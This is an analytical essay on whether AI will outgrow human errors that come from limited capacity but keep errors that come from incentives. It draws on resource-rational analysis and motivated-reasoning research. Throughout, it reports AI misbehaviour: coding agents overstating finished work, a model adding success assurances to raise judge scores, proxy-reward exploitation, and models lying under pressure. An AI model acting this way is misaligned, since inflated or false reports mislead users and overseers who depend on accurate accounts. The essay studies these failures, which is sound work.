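# Errors from limited capacity and errors from incentives: which human failures AI can be expected to outgrow

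## Two kinds of error and the prediction about AI

Two of the many causes of human error, limited capacity and incentives, each have a large research literature. People have limited memory, attention and time for calculation, so they forget, miscount and rely on rules of thumb. They also have a stake in the answer, and sometimes believe, report or do the wrong thing because they benefit from it. The distinction matters for AI because more computing power should reduce miscounting but has no obvious effect on motives. A natural prediction is therefore that as AI systems become more capable, they will outgrow errors from limited capacity but keep making errors from incentives.

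Suppose a coding assistant, an AI program that edits software and tests it, runs ten tests. Five pass, but it reports seven. The assistant may have lost its place in a long log and counted two passing tests twice. Or it may have counted correctly but reported seven because its training gave higher scores to reports with good news. The user sees the same number either way. Rereading the log would fix the first error but not the second, because in the second case the assistant already had the right count.

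The miscount is a capacity-limited error, which is a mistake, judged by the agent's own aim, that happens because time, memory, attention or computation is scarce. An agent is anything that acts, whether a person or an AI system. The inflated count is an incentive-driven error, which is a wrong belief, report or action that happens because it helps the agent get what it wants or do what somebody rewarded it for.

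*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations from ordinary use in which a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted the problem. In one, an agent added four items to a to-do list of six and reported fourteen pending. Wrong quantities like this made up only 3.2% of the 339 classified claims, while claims that overstated what the work had achieved made up 69.3%. These categories describe how a report departs from the record, so they don't show whether limited capacity or incentives caused the error. For example, an agent that reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository may not have noticed the mistake.

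Other evidence also leaves the cause open. In a separate sample of 435 reports drawn by Yang and colleagues, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim, often alongside genuine work. Outright faking seems rarer. In the small test projects of *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the fourteen agent set-ups never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done in any of their 12 runs. According to the forum post *why do models task game*, the same false claim of success can come from habit, self-persuasion or intent. Human failures have long raised the same difficulty. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of two people who fail an exam, one who tried to pass and one who did not much care.

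### Wrong by whose standard

Seven is wrong because it doesn't match the log. Whether the assistant also failed by its own standard depends on what it was aiming at. The miscounting assistant did, because it was aiming at an accurate report. The good-news assistant achieved what its training had pushed it towards, so it failed only by the user's standard. An AI system's "aim" can mean whatever outcome its behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not that is the task the user set, and the word need not imply an inner life.

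*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, compares the truth T, the model's belief B (the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions) and the statement S it makes when something in the situation favours a falsehood. The model is inaccurate when B ≠ T. It lies when S ≠ B and it intends the listener to believe S. In the test-report case, T = 5. The miscounting assistant has B = 7 and S = 7, so it is inaccurate but honest. The good-news assistant has B = 5 and S = 7, so its belief is accurate but it is lying.

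Comparing a person's statements with their beliefs can expose lies, but it cannot distinguish self-deception from an innocent mistake. Suppose a manager badly wants the project to be on schedule, skims the log, and stops checking once seven seems about right. Then B = 7 and S = 7, exactly as for the honest miscount, although a wish produced the belief. The belief serves the manager's wish to feel that things are going well but works against the wish to ship software that works. It still counts as incentive-driven under the definition above.

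### How a language model is made

Most of the evidence about AI comes from language models, and the way developers build them determines what incentives they can have. In the first stage of training, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) goes through an enormous body of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens slightly more likely. GPT-3 (2020) learned from over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, equates to one person talking without a break since the earliest pharaohs. This stage does not reward truth as such, because the best prediction of how a text full of mistakes continues may well be another mistake.

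Training on reward comes next, usually after some practice on example instructions with good responses. The model writes answers, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and a model can sometimes raise it without doing what they want. Yang and colleagues cite a real case similar to the good-news assistant. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how a computer would respond to an agent's actions, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from the judge but not its accuracy.

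Many recent models, called reasoning models, learn through reward training to write out intermediate working before they answer. This step is optional, and developers can often set a thinking budget, which limits how much working the model writes.

"Capability" means how well a system achieves aims across tasks, and researchers usually measure it by one of three stand-ins:

- **Model size**, the number of parameters. The average error in predicting text falls smoothly as size N grows, roughly in proportion to N^(−α) for some constant α. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, still call size an imperfect proxy for intelligence.
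- **Model generation**, a newer release against an older one. This is what users notice, but a new release can change the text, the size and the reward all at once.
- **Computation spent per answer**, mostly thinking. The parameters stay as they were, which makes for a cleaner experiment.

Model generations are getting harder to compare. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's international expert report, describes efforts to improve models as focusing increasingly on training after the prediction stage. That later training also introduces the rewards, so a newer model is likely to be both more capable and differently rewarded.

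The link between thinking and the consistency of a model's errors depends on whether thinking is measured by the budget the model has or the length it actually uses. Hägele and colleagues found that larger budgets made a model's errors somewhat more consistent across attempts. But when they split attempts at the same question by length, the longer ones had less consistent errors.

### Errors that belong to neither kind

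An assistant with a perfect memory and no stake in the result would still report the wrong count if the log left out two failures. Missing knowledge is a different problem from too little computation, because more thinking does not supply an absent fact (though it may prompt the assistant to look for it). In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line and reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Missing knowledge and bad incentives can also occur together. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats confident guessing as something that ordinary grading rewards. A model that guesses wrong lacks the fact, and it answers anyway because a guess scores better than admitting that it doesn't know.

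Habits copied from human text are a larger complication, since they can look exactly like human capacity limits. In anchoring, for instance, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured it by asking a model what share of something to allocate, with and without first asking whether the share should exceed 74%. They scored 32 such biases in two models, then swapped the instruction data, so that each model was trained on the examples originally meant for the other. The patterns of bias mostly stayed with the model that came out of the prediction stage, whereas they should have moved with the instruction data if that data had caused them.

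The models were small, and "the prediction stage" includes the text along with everything else that differed between them, so this does not prove that human writing is the cause. It does make it risky to assume that a model that anchors must be short of computation. It is also unclear how making a model larger affects a habit it has copied. Ren and colleagues note that larger models at first repeated popular misconceptions more often, but that still larger ones reversed the trend.

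A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sound reward. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a game-playing system that earned reward for picking up a coin. The coin initially appeared in one spot, and the system learned to go to that spot. Going there earns nothing once the coin is elsewhere, so incentive is a poor explanation of the behaviour. Lack of computation is also a poor explanation.

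Then there is plain randomness. A language model usually draws its words partly by chance, so the same request can produce different answers. Hägele and colleagues split error accordingly:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of an error that repeats on every attempt, and variance is the scatter around it. This distinction only partly matches the one between errors from incentives and errors from limited capacity. A system that miscounts every time because of the same duplicated line in the log is biased without any motive, and a preference for good news may show up in only one run out of five.

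### The two halves of the prediction

The prediction makes two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The claim about capacity is that errors caused by limited capacity become less common as AI systems become more capable. An error would be evidence against this claim if it stayed as common, or became more common, with greater size or more thinking, even though it defeated the system's own aim, the system had the relevant knowledge, and nothing rewarded the wrong answer. The comparison has to use the same tasks throughout, because people give harder tasks to better systems, so the total number of failures could rise even as systems get better at every task.

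The prediction could hold even if some errors never disappear. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that some classes of error follow from the nature of computation and persist at any scale, but all the others could still fade. The forum post *Biased AI heuristics* raises a possibility that is harder to reconcile with the prediction, that an extremely capable AI could still be full of rules of thumb that differ from human ones. There is already some sign of uneven ability. The report that heise online summarised in early 2026 found that models which excel in complex settings still failed at counting objects.

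The claim about incentives is that incentive-driven errors do not fade as capability rises, though they need not grow. A fall in such errors would refute it only if the incentive stayed the same while capability rose, and that condition is hard to meet. If a developer starts penalising false test reports and the next release stops making them, this does not refute the claim, because the reward changed. The *International AI Safety Report* credits training on human feedback with a substantial reduction in offensive output, which is also an improvement from changing the reward.

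Comparing models of different sizes within one family is a fairer test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) does this for two families, on tasks where a performance target conflicts with a rule. Misbehaviour rose with size in one family and fell in the other. The fall counts against the claim, provided the training was the same. The researchers presume it was, but this is hard to check because one of the larger models is proprietary.

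The two claims can be tested separately. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty under pressure.

The prediction mostly has to be pieced together from two literatures, one on limited minds and one on motives and rewards. In the first, Griffiths comes closest to stating it. He argues that limits on time, computation and communication shape human intelligence, and that AI systems free of some of those limits may lack the resulting traits. But his examples are mostly strengths, such as learning quickly and breaking problems into parts. He makes the link to mistakes in an earlier talk, Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, which presents some biases as a sensible use of scarce computation (an approach known as resource-rational analysis). The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people who know better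 still eat too much sugar and fat, which is "not a question of limited calculation". Griffiths agreed that his account does not cover every case.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the OpenAI paper on Codex, an early code-writing model, distinguishes incompetence from misalignment. A system is incompetent if it fails because it lacks the ability, and misaligned if it could do what the user wants, and could tell that the user wants it, but does something else. The paper says misalignment is "likely to become worse, not better" as capabilities increase. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) draws the same distinction, between harms caused by misdirected competence and harms caused by incompetence.

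*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* supports the claim with an experiment in which Codex attempted 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were clean. Instructing it to write correct code regardless helped only a little, and the gap widened with model size. The widening gap is limited evidence, because it can widen even when code improves in both conditions, as long as it improves faster after clean examples. The error also doesn't fit the claim about incentives well, since no grader had preferred the bugs. Codex had learned to continue text in the manner of the text before it, so it imitated the buggy examples, and more capability might or might not correct this.

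## Why limited capacity produces errors, and what more capacity should do

In two papers of 1955 and 1956, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon began to explain how a shortage of time or computation leads to wrong answers. In the standard economic model of choice, people pick the action with the highest expected utility, which means rating every possible outcome, weighting each rating by its probability and adding up the results. Simon argued that people can't do this, and that a sensible strategy has to suit both the world and the limits of the mind using it. One such strategy is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second, because all its payoffs lie between $5.50 and $9.75, and never look at the remaining five, one of which might have paid more.

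From the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented many ways in which people's judgements break the rules of logic and probability. They attributed these errors to heuristics, quick rules of thumb that sometimes fail. Researchers in this tradition often blamed limited minds without saying which limit they meant or how it led to the error. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, add that so many heuristics have now been proposed that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use. They borrow a more exact idea from AI research of the 1980s and 1990s on programs that had to act in real time on limited hardware. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths apply that standard to the human brain.

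### The best strategy a mind can run

Their definition picks, from all the strategies a mind can run, the one with the highest expected payoff after subtracting the cost of computation:

h* = argmax over h in H_B of { 𝔼[u(result)] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] }

- h is a heuristic, here meaning any procedure for reaching a single judgement or decision. "Argmax" selects the h that makes the expression in braces largest, and h* is that best heuristic.
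- B is the brain, and H_B is the set of heuristics it can run.
- The result is the judgement, decision or change of belief that h produces, and u(result) is its utility, or how good it is for the person.
- t_h is the time h takes, ρ (rho) is the amount of mental resources it ties up, and λ (lambda) is what one unit of those resources would be worth elsewhere for one unit of time.
- 𝔼 is an expected value, an average weighted by probability. Both averages depend on the heuristic, the brain, the environment E, and the starting state s₀, which consists of what the person has observed (o) and already believes (b₀).

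The cost term explains why a well-designed mind would still make mistakes. Thinking longer about one decision leaves less time for later ones, and the world may change in the meantime. If the extra accuracy of a slow method doesn't make up for the delay, the formula favours a quick method that is sometimes wrong.

Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly found the strategies already, and that a person just uses one rather than solving this equation before each decision. Solving it each time would take more thought than it saved. Since these processes work from incomplete information about the world, a second version of the formula averages over all the environments that fit the information available so far.

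The theory can explain a common habit in repeated choices between two options with random payoffs. If one option wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, people tend to choose the first about 70% of the time. They win 58% of turns this way, but would win 70% by always choosing the first. Vul and colleagues, cited by Lieder and Griffiths, worked out how many times a person should mentally simulate the outcome before choosing. One simulation is enough if acting takes at most three times as long as simulating, and choosing from one simulation produces exactly this habit. Higher stakes justify more simulations, and people move towards always choosing the better option as pay rises. So if people make an error less often when paid more, that doesn't by itself show that incentives caused it, because higher pay can also make more thought worthwhile.

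### Anchoring as stopping early

Lieder and Griffiths explain anchoring in the same way. A person starts from an initial guess and adjusts it repeatedly, but stops while the estimate is still too close to the guess because further adjustment isn't worth the time. In their model, each adjustment is a randomly proposed change that the person accepts or rejects, and enough adjustments would converge on the best possible inference. They report that the model fits many measured anchoring effects.

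A simpler version with made-up numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the first guess is 60, so the error is 40 units. Each step of adjustment removes 20% of the remaining error, which leaves 40 × 0.8ⁿ after n steps. Each step adds 1 point to a total penalty, and so does each unit of error left at the end.

After nine steps the error is 5.4. A tenth step removes 1.07 units of error, just above the 1 unit needed to make a step worth taking, and leaves an error of 4.3. An eleventh would remove only 0.86, so it is best to stop after ten steps and answer 95.7. That answer is still biased toward the first guess, although the person had the right method and wanted the right answer.

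If each step takes effort c and removes a share r of the remaining error e, another step is worth taking only while r × e is greater than c. Adjustment therefore stops once the remaining error falls below c/r. The table applies this rule to the same first guess under different conditions.

| Cost per step (c) | Share of error removed per step (r) | Stop below (c/r) | Steps taken | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
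| 1 | 20% | 5 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.5 | 20 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 5 | 103 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2% | 50 | 0 | 40 |

Cutting the effort per step to a tenth reduces the error on the original problem from 4.3 to 0.46. If the problem then becomes ten times harder, so that each step removes a tenth as much, the stopping point returns to 5 and the error is 5.0, slightly larger than the original 4.3. The extra capacity has still helped a lot, because without it the harder problem wouldn't have justified a single step and the error would have stayed at 40. But someone who compared only the 4.3 and the 5.0 might conclude that the extra capacity had achieved nothing.

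So the theory predicts that errors from limited capacity fade as more computation becomes available for the same task, but can return when the task gets harder.

### Why errors come back on harder tasks

Children provide some evidence for this, since their memory and control of attention grow with age. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's paper, Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin describe an experiment in which six- and seven-year-olds combined what they sensed with learned patterns as well as adults did when the task was simple. In another study, children aged five to seven matched adults on easy tests of memory for locations, but their performance fell rapidly as the tests got harder, while the adults' did not. Even four-year-olds could hold information in mind and suppress an automatic response as long as the rules stayed the same, but thirteen-year-olds still could not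 switch between rules as flexibly as adults. Children also know less than adults, so capacity may not be the whole explanation, but we would expect from the stopping rule that a gap would open as the task gets harder.

Some tasks need so much more computation as they grow that faster computers help only a little. Isaac Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, gives the example of working out which things cause which others. Exact reasoning requires considering every possible arrangement of causes, and the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even if it only doubled with each extra variable, a computer a thousand times faster could handle just ten more variables in the same time. Approximating often helps, but for many common kinds of inference no fast method guarantees even a fixed degree of accuracy in every case. A system may still do well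 on the cases it meets in practice.

Extra capacity can also increase error on a fixed task, because it can make a new strategy possible as well as making an old one easier. Suppose the person in the first row of the table learns a shortcut that gets within 4.9 units in one step. The total of error and thinking falls from 14.3 to 5.9, so the shortcut is an improvement, even though the error itself rises from 4.3 to 4.9.

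Tight limits can help a learner. Bejjanki and Aslin cite a 1993 study in which artificial neural networks that began with restricted resources learned grammatical structure better than unrestricted ones. The restriction kept them from searching for complicated patterns too early and getting stuck. It is unclear how far this applies to modern networks, which are vastly larger.

### Limits that machines need not share

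Griffiths traces both the errors and the efficiency of human thinking to the same three limits. A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from, one brain to think with, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. These limits make each other worse, because someone who is short of time can't add a second brain and has to put the problem into words to get help from other people.

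Machines can escape all three limits. Developers can often collect more data. AlphaGo, which beat one of the best human players of the board game Go, had several human lifetimes of simulated play. Developers can also add processors and copy what one system has learned directly to another. Griffiths gives the example that being eaten by a tiger may not be a bad outcome for a system that can pass on what it learned.

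The Rubik's cube shows how different the resulting methods can be. Twenty moves are enough to solve it from any position, but Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as a gigantic lookup table without much underlying structure. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves because they need methods they can remember, and those methods fit into a short booklet.

In terms of the formula, more hardware reduces the time a given strategy takes, and more memory adds strategies to the set H_B. Both should reduce the errors that people make because they lack time or memory. But a machine without human limits can still have other limits. Griffiths points to systems that must respond quickly, as in driving or healthcare, and systems that must learn a new user's preferences from a few examples. A space probe might face all the human limits at once, since it has little power, must act on its own,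 and can exchange only a few slow messages with Earth.

A cap on a language model's thinking budget is a more everyday limit. In the anchoring example, a cap of 20 steps would be ample for the original problem at the low penalty per step. On the harder version, it would leave an error of 26.7, even though the gain in accuracy would have justified continuing to 103 steps.

### Constraints invented to fit the behaviour

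A theorist can look for a limit that would make almost any mistake the best available choice. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that the theory becomes meaningless at the extreme, since a brain's structure constrains it to do whatever it does. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that the constraints have little in common. Models of decisions use time, models of reasoning use the number of variables a person can consider, and models of language use the effort of communicating. Bates and his colleagues would rather use a single constraint throughout, the amount of information a mental process can carry.

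In *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) reply to the commentators. They maintain that limited time and limited memory are different constraints, and that a single measure of information wouldn't capture how much computation a person can do with that information. They also say that modellers can't assume whatever constraints they like, because each one must be supported by evidence or tested afterwards.

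The anchoring example shows what such a test would involve. If a person stops after ten steps, a theorist can make this optimal by setting the penalty for each step between about 0.86 and 1.07. The fit proves nothing yet, because the theorist chose the penalty to produce it. But with the same penalty, the person should stop after 13 to 15 steps on a problem where each step removes 10% of the error. If they carry on to 30, either the penalty was wrong or they don't stop at the best point.

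The theory has made some successful predictions. A computer search for the best strategy in certain low-stakes gambles found a heuristic that psychologists hadn't described before, which is to look only at the most likely outcome and take the first gamble that pays enough if it happens. A follow-up experiment found that people do use this heuristic when it is optimal. Other comparisons have gone against the idea that people are optimal, which shows that the theory can't be made to fit every result. In simple visual judgements, people gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy would justify. In planning tasks, they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off and agreed with the optimal strategy on only about 55% of their mental steps.

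Still, the objection is strong wherever nobody has measured the limit independently. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that measuring it is difficult, which can make their models hard to refute in practice. Another commentator, Cvetomir Dimov, notes that many successful applications hardly depend on the details of the mind's limits. Lieder and Griffiths suggest in their reply that assuming optimal behaviour can help researchers work out the limits. That may be useful, but data used to infer the limits this way can't also count as evidence that the behaviour was optimal.

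This matters most for the division between capacity and incentives when errors look motivated. Lieder and Griffiths include confirmation bias and wishful thinking among the biases that rational models can explain. Davis and Marcus respond that the models of confirmation bias cover only the habit of testing what one's current theory predicts, not the case of someone who believes the moon landings were faked, remembers everything that supports this and forgets the rest. An explanation of the testing habit may not extend to everything else called confirmation bias.

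Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues raise a harder case from a 1975 experiment. People who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news report about newly discovered letters, in which the New Testament's writers admitted that he was not divinely born. Those who accepted the report as true came to believe more strongly that he was the Son of God. Stopping an adjustment early explains why a belief moves too little, but not why it moves the wrong way. Lieder and Griffiths reply that other researchers have published rational models of such reactions, but they don't address an objection Mandelbaum and colleagues had already made, that such models rely on people distrusting the source, while these readers had accepted what it said.

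### Whether this is a standard of rationality

Lieder and Griffiths propose to redefine "cognitive bias" as a departure from the best strategy a person's limited cognitive resources allow, rather than from logic or probability theory. By that definition, the person who stops 4.3 units short isn't biased.

The philosopher Matteo Colombo asks why anyone ought to meet this standard. Defenders of expected utility theory can argue for theirs by showing, for example, that someone whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. It isn't obvious that such arguments apply to a mind for which thinking takes time and effort. Colombo also asks when a departure from the standard would count as irrational, given that people may need heuristics even for choosing their heuristics. Christopher Kalbach, another philosopher, thinks the theory behind this standard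 confuses how minds are with how they ought to be. His example is Timon in *The Lion King*, who believes that the stars are fireflies stuck in the sky. The belief takes little effort and does no harm, so under the theory Timon appears to use his mental resources very well, while Galileo appears to have wasted his.

In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths base the standard on expected utility theory. A resource-rational mind does as well in the long run as its limits allow. They argue that Galileo is not a counterexample, because thousands of hours of astronomy can be a rational investment for someone who values knowledge above everything else. They accept that rationality has to be judged relative to a person's goals, limits and surroundings. They also agree that people are not perfectly resource-rational, and say that they assume optimality as a way to generate hypotheses about the mind.

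This deals with Galileo's case, but it makes rationality hard to judge from outside, since an observer must first know what the person values. The article is also inconsistent, as Dobromir Rahnev complains, because it sometimes presents its method as a claim that people really are resource-rational. The prediction about AI doesn't depend on whether they are. An estimate that is 4.3 units off is equally wrong whether or not it was rational to stop there, and the prediction requires only that the error arose because further thought would have taken more time or effort.

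### Shortcuts that outlast their limits

Kimele Persaud and colleagues, who study child development, raise a more serious difficulty for the prediction. They imagine a child who adopts a narrow way of searching for answers because of a small working memory. The child's memory then grows, but by then the narrow search is a habit, and it isn't clear what would make the child reconsider it.

In the anchoring example, suppose someone learned to stop after ten steps when each step cost 1, and the cost then falls to 0.1. If they keep the habit, they leave available capacity unused, and their error stays at 4.3 when it could be 0.46. On the harder problem, the same habit produces an error of 32.7 when it could be 5.0.

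Lieder and Griffiths don't answer this directly. They reply that a growing child can perform more kinds of computation and that practice may make them less demanding. This explains why a better strategy becomes available, but not why the child would switch to it. In their original article, they accept that a complete theory must explain how people learn to use their resources well. Davis makes the related criticism that models of this kind may justify a pattern of behaviour without explaining how people develop it.

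There is evidence that people revise some of their shortcuts. Lieder and Griffiths cite a study in which people relied on planning or habit depending on how much time they had. But their defence of human memory suggests that other shortcuts persist. Davis and Marcus complained that people recognise hundreds of old schoolmates yet can't remember a ten-digit passport number. Lieder and Griffiths answer that memory may have evolved for finding one's way and dealing with other people, which mattered more than remembering long numbers. If so, memory is still adapted to conditions that no longer hold.

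A language model that copied anchoring from human writing would have the shortcut without the limit that produced it in people. Extra computation would remove a copied error like this only if the model used it to check or replace the shortcut, which it might not do.

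## Why motives and objectives produce errors, and what more capacity should do

People sometimes refuse free and reliable information, which someone who errs only because thinking takes time should welcome. *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* (Bénabou, 2015) gives the example of Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder that a carrier's child has a 50% chance of inheriting. Researchers followed 700 people who had a parent with the gene but had not taken the genetic test, which is fully accurate. As symptoms worsened, clinicians' estimates of the participants' risk rose as high as 99%, but the participants' own estimates stayed close to 40% on average. At nearly every stage about 15% put their risk at zero, and fewer than 5% ever took the test. In decisions such as retiring early or having children, those who stayed untested behaved much like people who were at no risk.

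These people had the means to work out their risk. In standard decision theory, information can't make someone who is choosing alone worse off, because they can ignore whatever doesn't help. To explain why people refuse information, a theory has to allow that they value some beliefs for reasons other than accuracy.

### How people reach the conclusions they want

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the most influential account of the process, distinguishes the wish to reach an accurate conclusion, whatever it is, from the wish to reach a particular one. Both wishes affect which memories and rules a person applies to a problem. A student who wants to expect good grades may remember past successes more readily than failures, and may even come up with a theory of why their personality suits academic work. The student doesn't notice that the search was one-sided, or that other memories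 would have supported the opposite conclusion just as well.

But people can't believe whatever they like. Kunda argues that they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the unwelcome conclusion if they fail. How far a belief shifts therefore depends on how strongly the person wants it to be true and how well they can justify it. More reasoning ability could make justification easier, which is the main theoretical reason to doubt that intelligence eliminates this kind of error.

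### What a false belief can be worth

*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) treats beliefs as goods that people consume and invest in. Some beliefs are pleasant in themselves, such as a good opinion of oneself or hope about one's health. Others are useful, such as confidence, which helps people persevere. People who have convinced themselves of their own talent or honesty also find it easier to convince others.

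In Bénabou's formal model, ignorance can leave you better off. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a project takes 10 units of effort and returns 30 if you are talented and 15 if you aren't, and that the two are equally likely. The project is worth doing either way, but when the time comes to work, the effort feels like 20 because people give immediate effort too much weight. If you don't know whether you are talented, you expect a return of 22.5 and do the work, for an average gain of 12.5. If you find out first, you do the work only if you are talented, so you gain 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 10. Finding out therefore lowers your average gain by 2.5, and if you do learn that you aren't talented, you are better off disbelieving it.

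Better self-control would make this false belief pointless. So some motivated errors depend on a human limit, though it is a limit of willpower rather than memory or computation. A machine that kept working without encouragement would not need the belief.

Bénabou and Tirole describe several ways of protecting a valued belief. People can avoid the news, as those who refused the test did. They can explain away news they have already received, for instance by treating each symptom as minor. They can also manufacture evidence, like the patient who takes on something strenuous or dangerous as proof that all is well. People who suspect that they forget bad news can discount their optimism somewhat, but their belief stays too rosy as long as they can't reconstruct exactly what they forgot.

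Groups can make this worse. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that denial spreads most readily where it does the most harm. If managers ignore warnings and keep investing in a failing project, the eventual loss grows. The truth then becomes more frightening for an employee who can't easily leave, which gives them a stronger reason to deny it.

### Signs of a motive

Bénabou and Tirole list three signs that distinguish motivated beliefs from fixed rules of thumb. One is that the direction of the error depends on what the person wants. If someone insecure about their looks gets an ambiguous comment, a fixed tendency to confirm existing beliefs would make them take it as criticism, but most people find a way to interpret it favorably. The direction can also reverse when a gloomy belief is more useful. For example, an athlete who needs a reason to train may put past wins down to luck.

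Another sign is that analytical skill doesn't usually protect people from motivated errors. If these errors came from limited reasoning, better reasoners should make fewer of them, as they do for several other biases. But *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Seth Herd, 2026) reports that knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce motivated bias. This is enough for the prediction about AI, which requires only that motivated errors persist. Bénabou and Tirole cite a stronger result from Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which the most numerate people were the most biased on politically charged questions such as gun control, but that result now looks doubtful because Herd reports that such effects have not replicated.

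The remaining sign is anger. People often react with outrage when somebody challenges their religion or politics. People who are short of time may turn down information, but they have no reason to resent it. This sign is little help with a language model, because the model could have learned to write angrily from human text.

Even in people, the signs can be hard to read. *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (Bénabou, 2021) notes that motivated thinking can "hide behind" cognitive limitations, as when a person honestly finds a report too long to read but would have read a more flattering one. Loose use of the term "confirmation bias" adds to the difficulty. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) points out that the people in Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, which introduced the idea, needn't have wanted their guesses to be right, yet psychologists later applied the same term to many kinds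 of wishful thinking.

Psychologists also disagree about what sort of wish motivated reasoning requires. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) gives the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy, and who may resist the news to protect a pleasure or because being a coffee drinker is part of who they are. If motivated reasoning always required a self-image, it would be unclear whether a machine could engage in it. But the paper cites evidence of something similar in abstract learning tasks unrelated to a person's identity. Nobody knows yet whether this effect and identity-based motivated reasoning share a mechanism.

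### How far a belief should bend

A simple model, which is an illustration and much cruder than Bénabou and Tirole's, shows what more ability might do. Let d be the distance between a person's belief and what the evidence supports. The person picks the d that maximises

v·d − ½(s + m)·d²

- v is the value of each unit of distortion, in pleasure or usefulness.
- s is how costly it is to act on a wrong belief.
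- m is how much effort it takes to justify one.

Because the penalties grow with the square of d, they are small for slight distortions but rise steeply as d increases. The best d is where the gain from each added unit of distortion, v, equals the added penalty, (s + m)·d, which gives d = v/(s + m).

| Situation | v | s | m | Best distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
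| Person gets better at justifying | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Being wrong becomes more costly | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Person has twice as much to enjoy and to lose | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.57 |

Someone who becomes better at justifying beliefs ends up further from the truth. Even when justification takes no effort, though, the distortion reaches only 0.67, because the penalty for being wrong limits it. Greater ability could also reduce the distortion. A better reasoner can invent better excuses but may also see through them, in which case m would rise. The model can't determine which effect is larger.

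Raising the stakes of being wrong has a clearer effect, which fits Bénabou and Tirole's observation that people distort beliefs most where mistakes do them little harm. Voting is the usual example, since one vote almost never decides an election. But higher stakes don't always help. A homeowner with all their savings in one house loses more by misjudging the market, but also has more reason to want prices to rise. When both double, as in the last row of the table, the distortion goes up slightly.

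All of this assumes that people act on the beliefs they profess. Herd argues that people with unlimited cognitive capacity could believe the truth while claiming to believe whatever works. In the model, such a person would base every decision on an accurate private belief, so the harm from being wrong would no longer limit what they tell others. With v = 2 and m = 1, the best distortion in their statements would be v/m = 2, or four times the starting value, unless other people punished them for lying. This applies only to beliefs that are useful because of how others respond, since a comforting belief comforts only people who actually hold it.

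So greater capability could turn self-deception into lying. Beliefs (B in the MASK benchmark) would become more accurate, while statements (S) would become less accurate. A test that measured only the accuracy of beliefs would show an improvement, even though listeners would be getting worse information.

### When the reward favours the wrong action

The blog post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* suggests how wishes could come to influence beliefs. If you visit lion country and a lion mauls you, your brain should become less inclined to plan such trips. Reinforcement learning, which means doing more of what led to reward and less of what led to pain, works well for plans like these. But if the brain applied the same rule to perception, it could learn to recognise lions less often, because recognising one is also unpleasant, and that would put you in serious danger.

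Language models also learn by reinforcement, with a score playing the role that feelings play in people. The resulting errors can look motivated even if the model has no motives. This can happen if the score sometimes favours a wrong answer and the training process finds such answers.

Suppose that 1% of the actions open to an agent raise the proxy more than honest work does but deliver nothing of value. The agent examines n actions at random and takes the one with the highest proxy score. It will take a worthless action whenever it finds at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

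| Actions examined | Chance of failure if 1% exploit the proxy | Chance of failure if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

An agent that can examine more actions is more capable in the ordinary sense, but here it fails more often. Under the stopping rule for anchoring, greater capacity reduced errors because each extra step brought the answer closer to what the person wanted.

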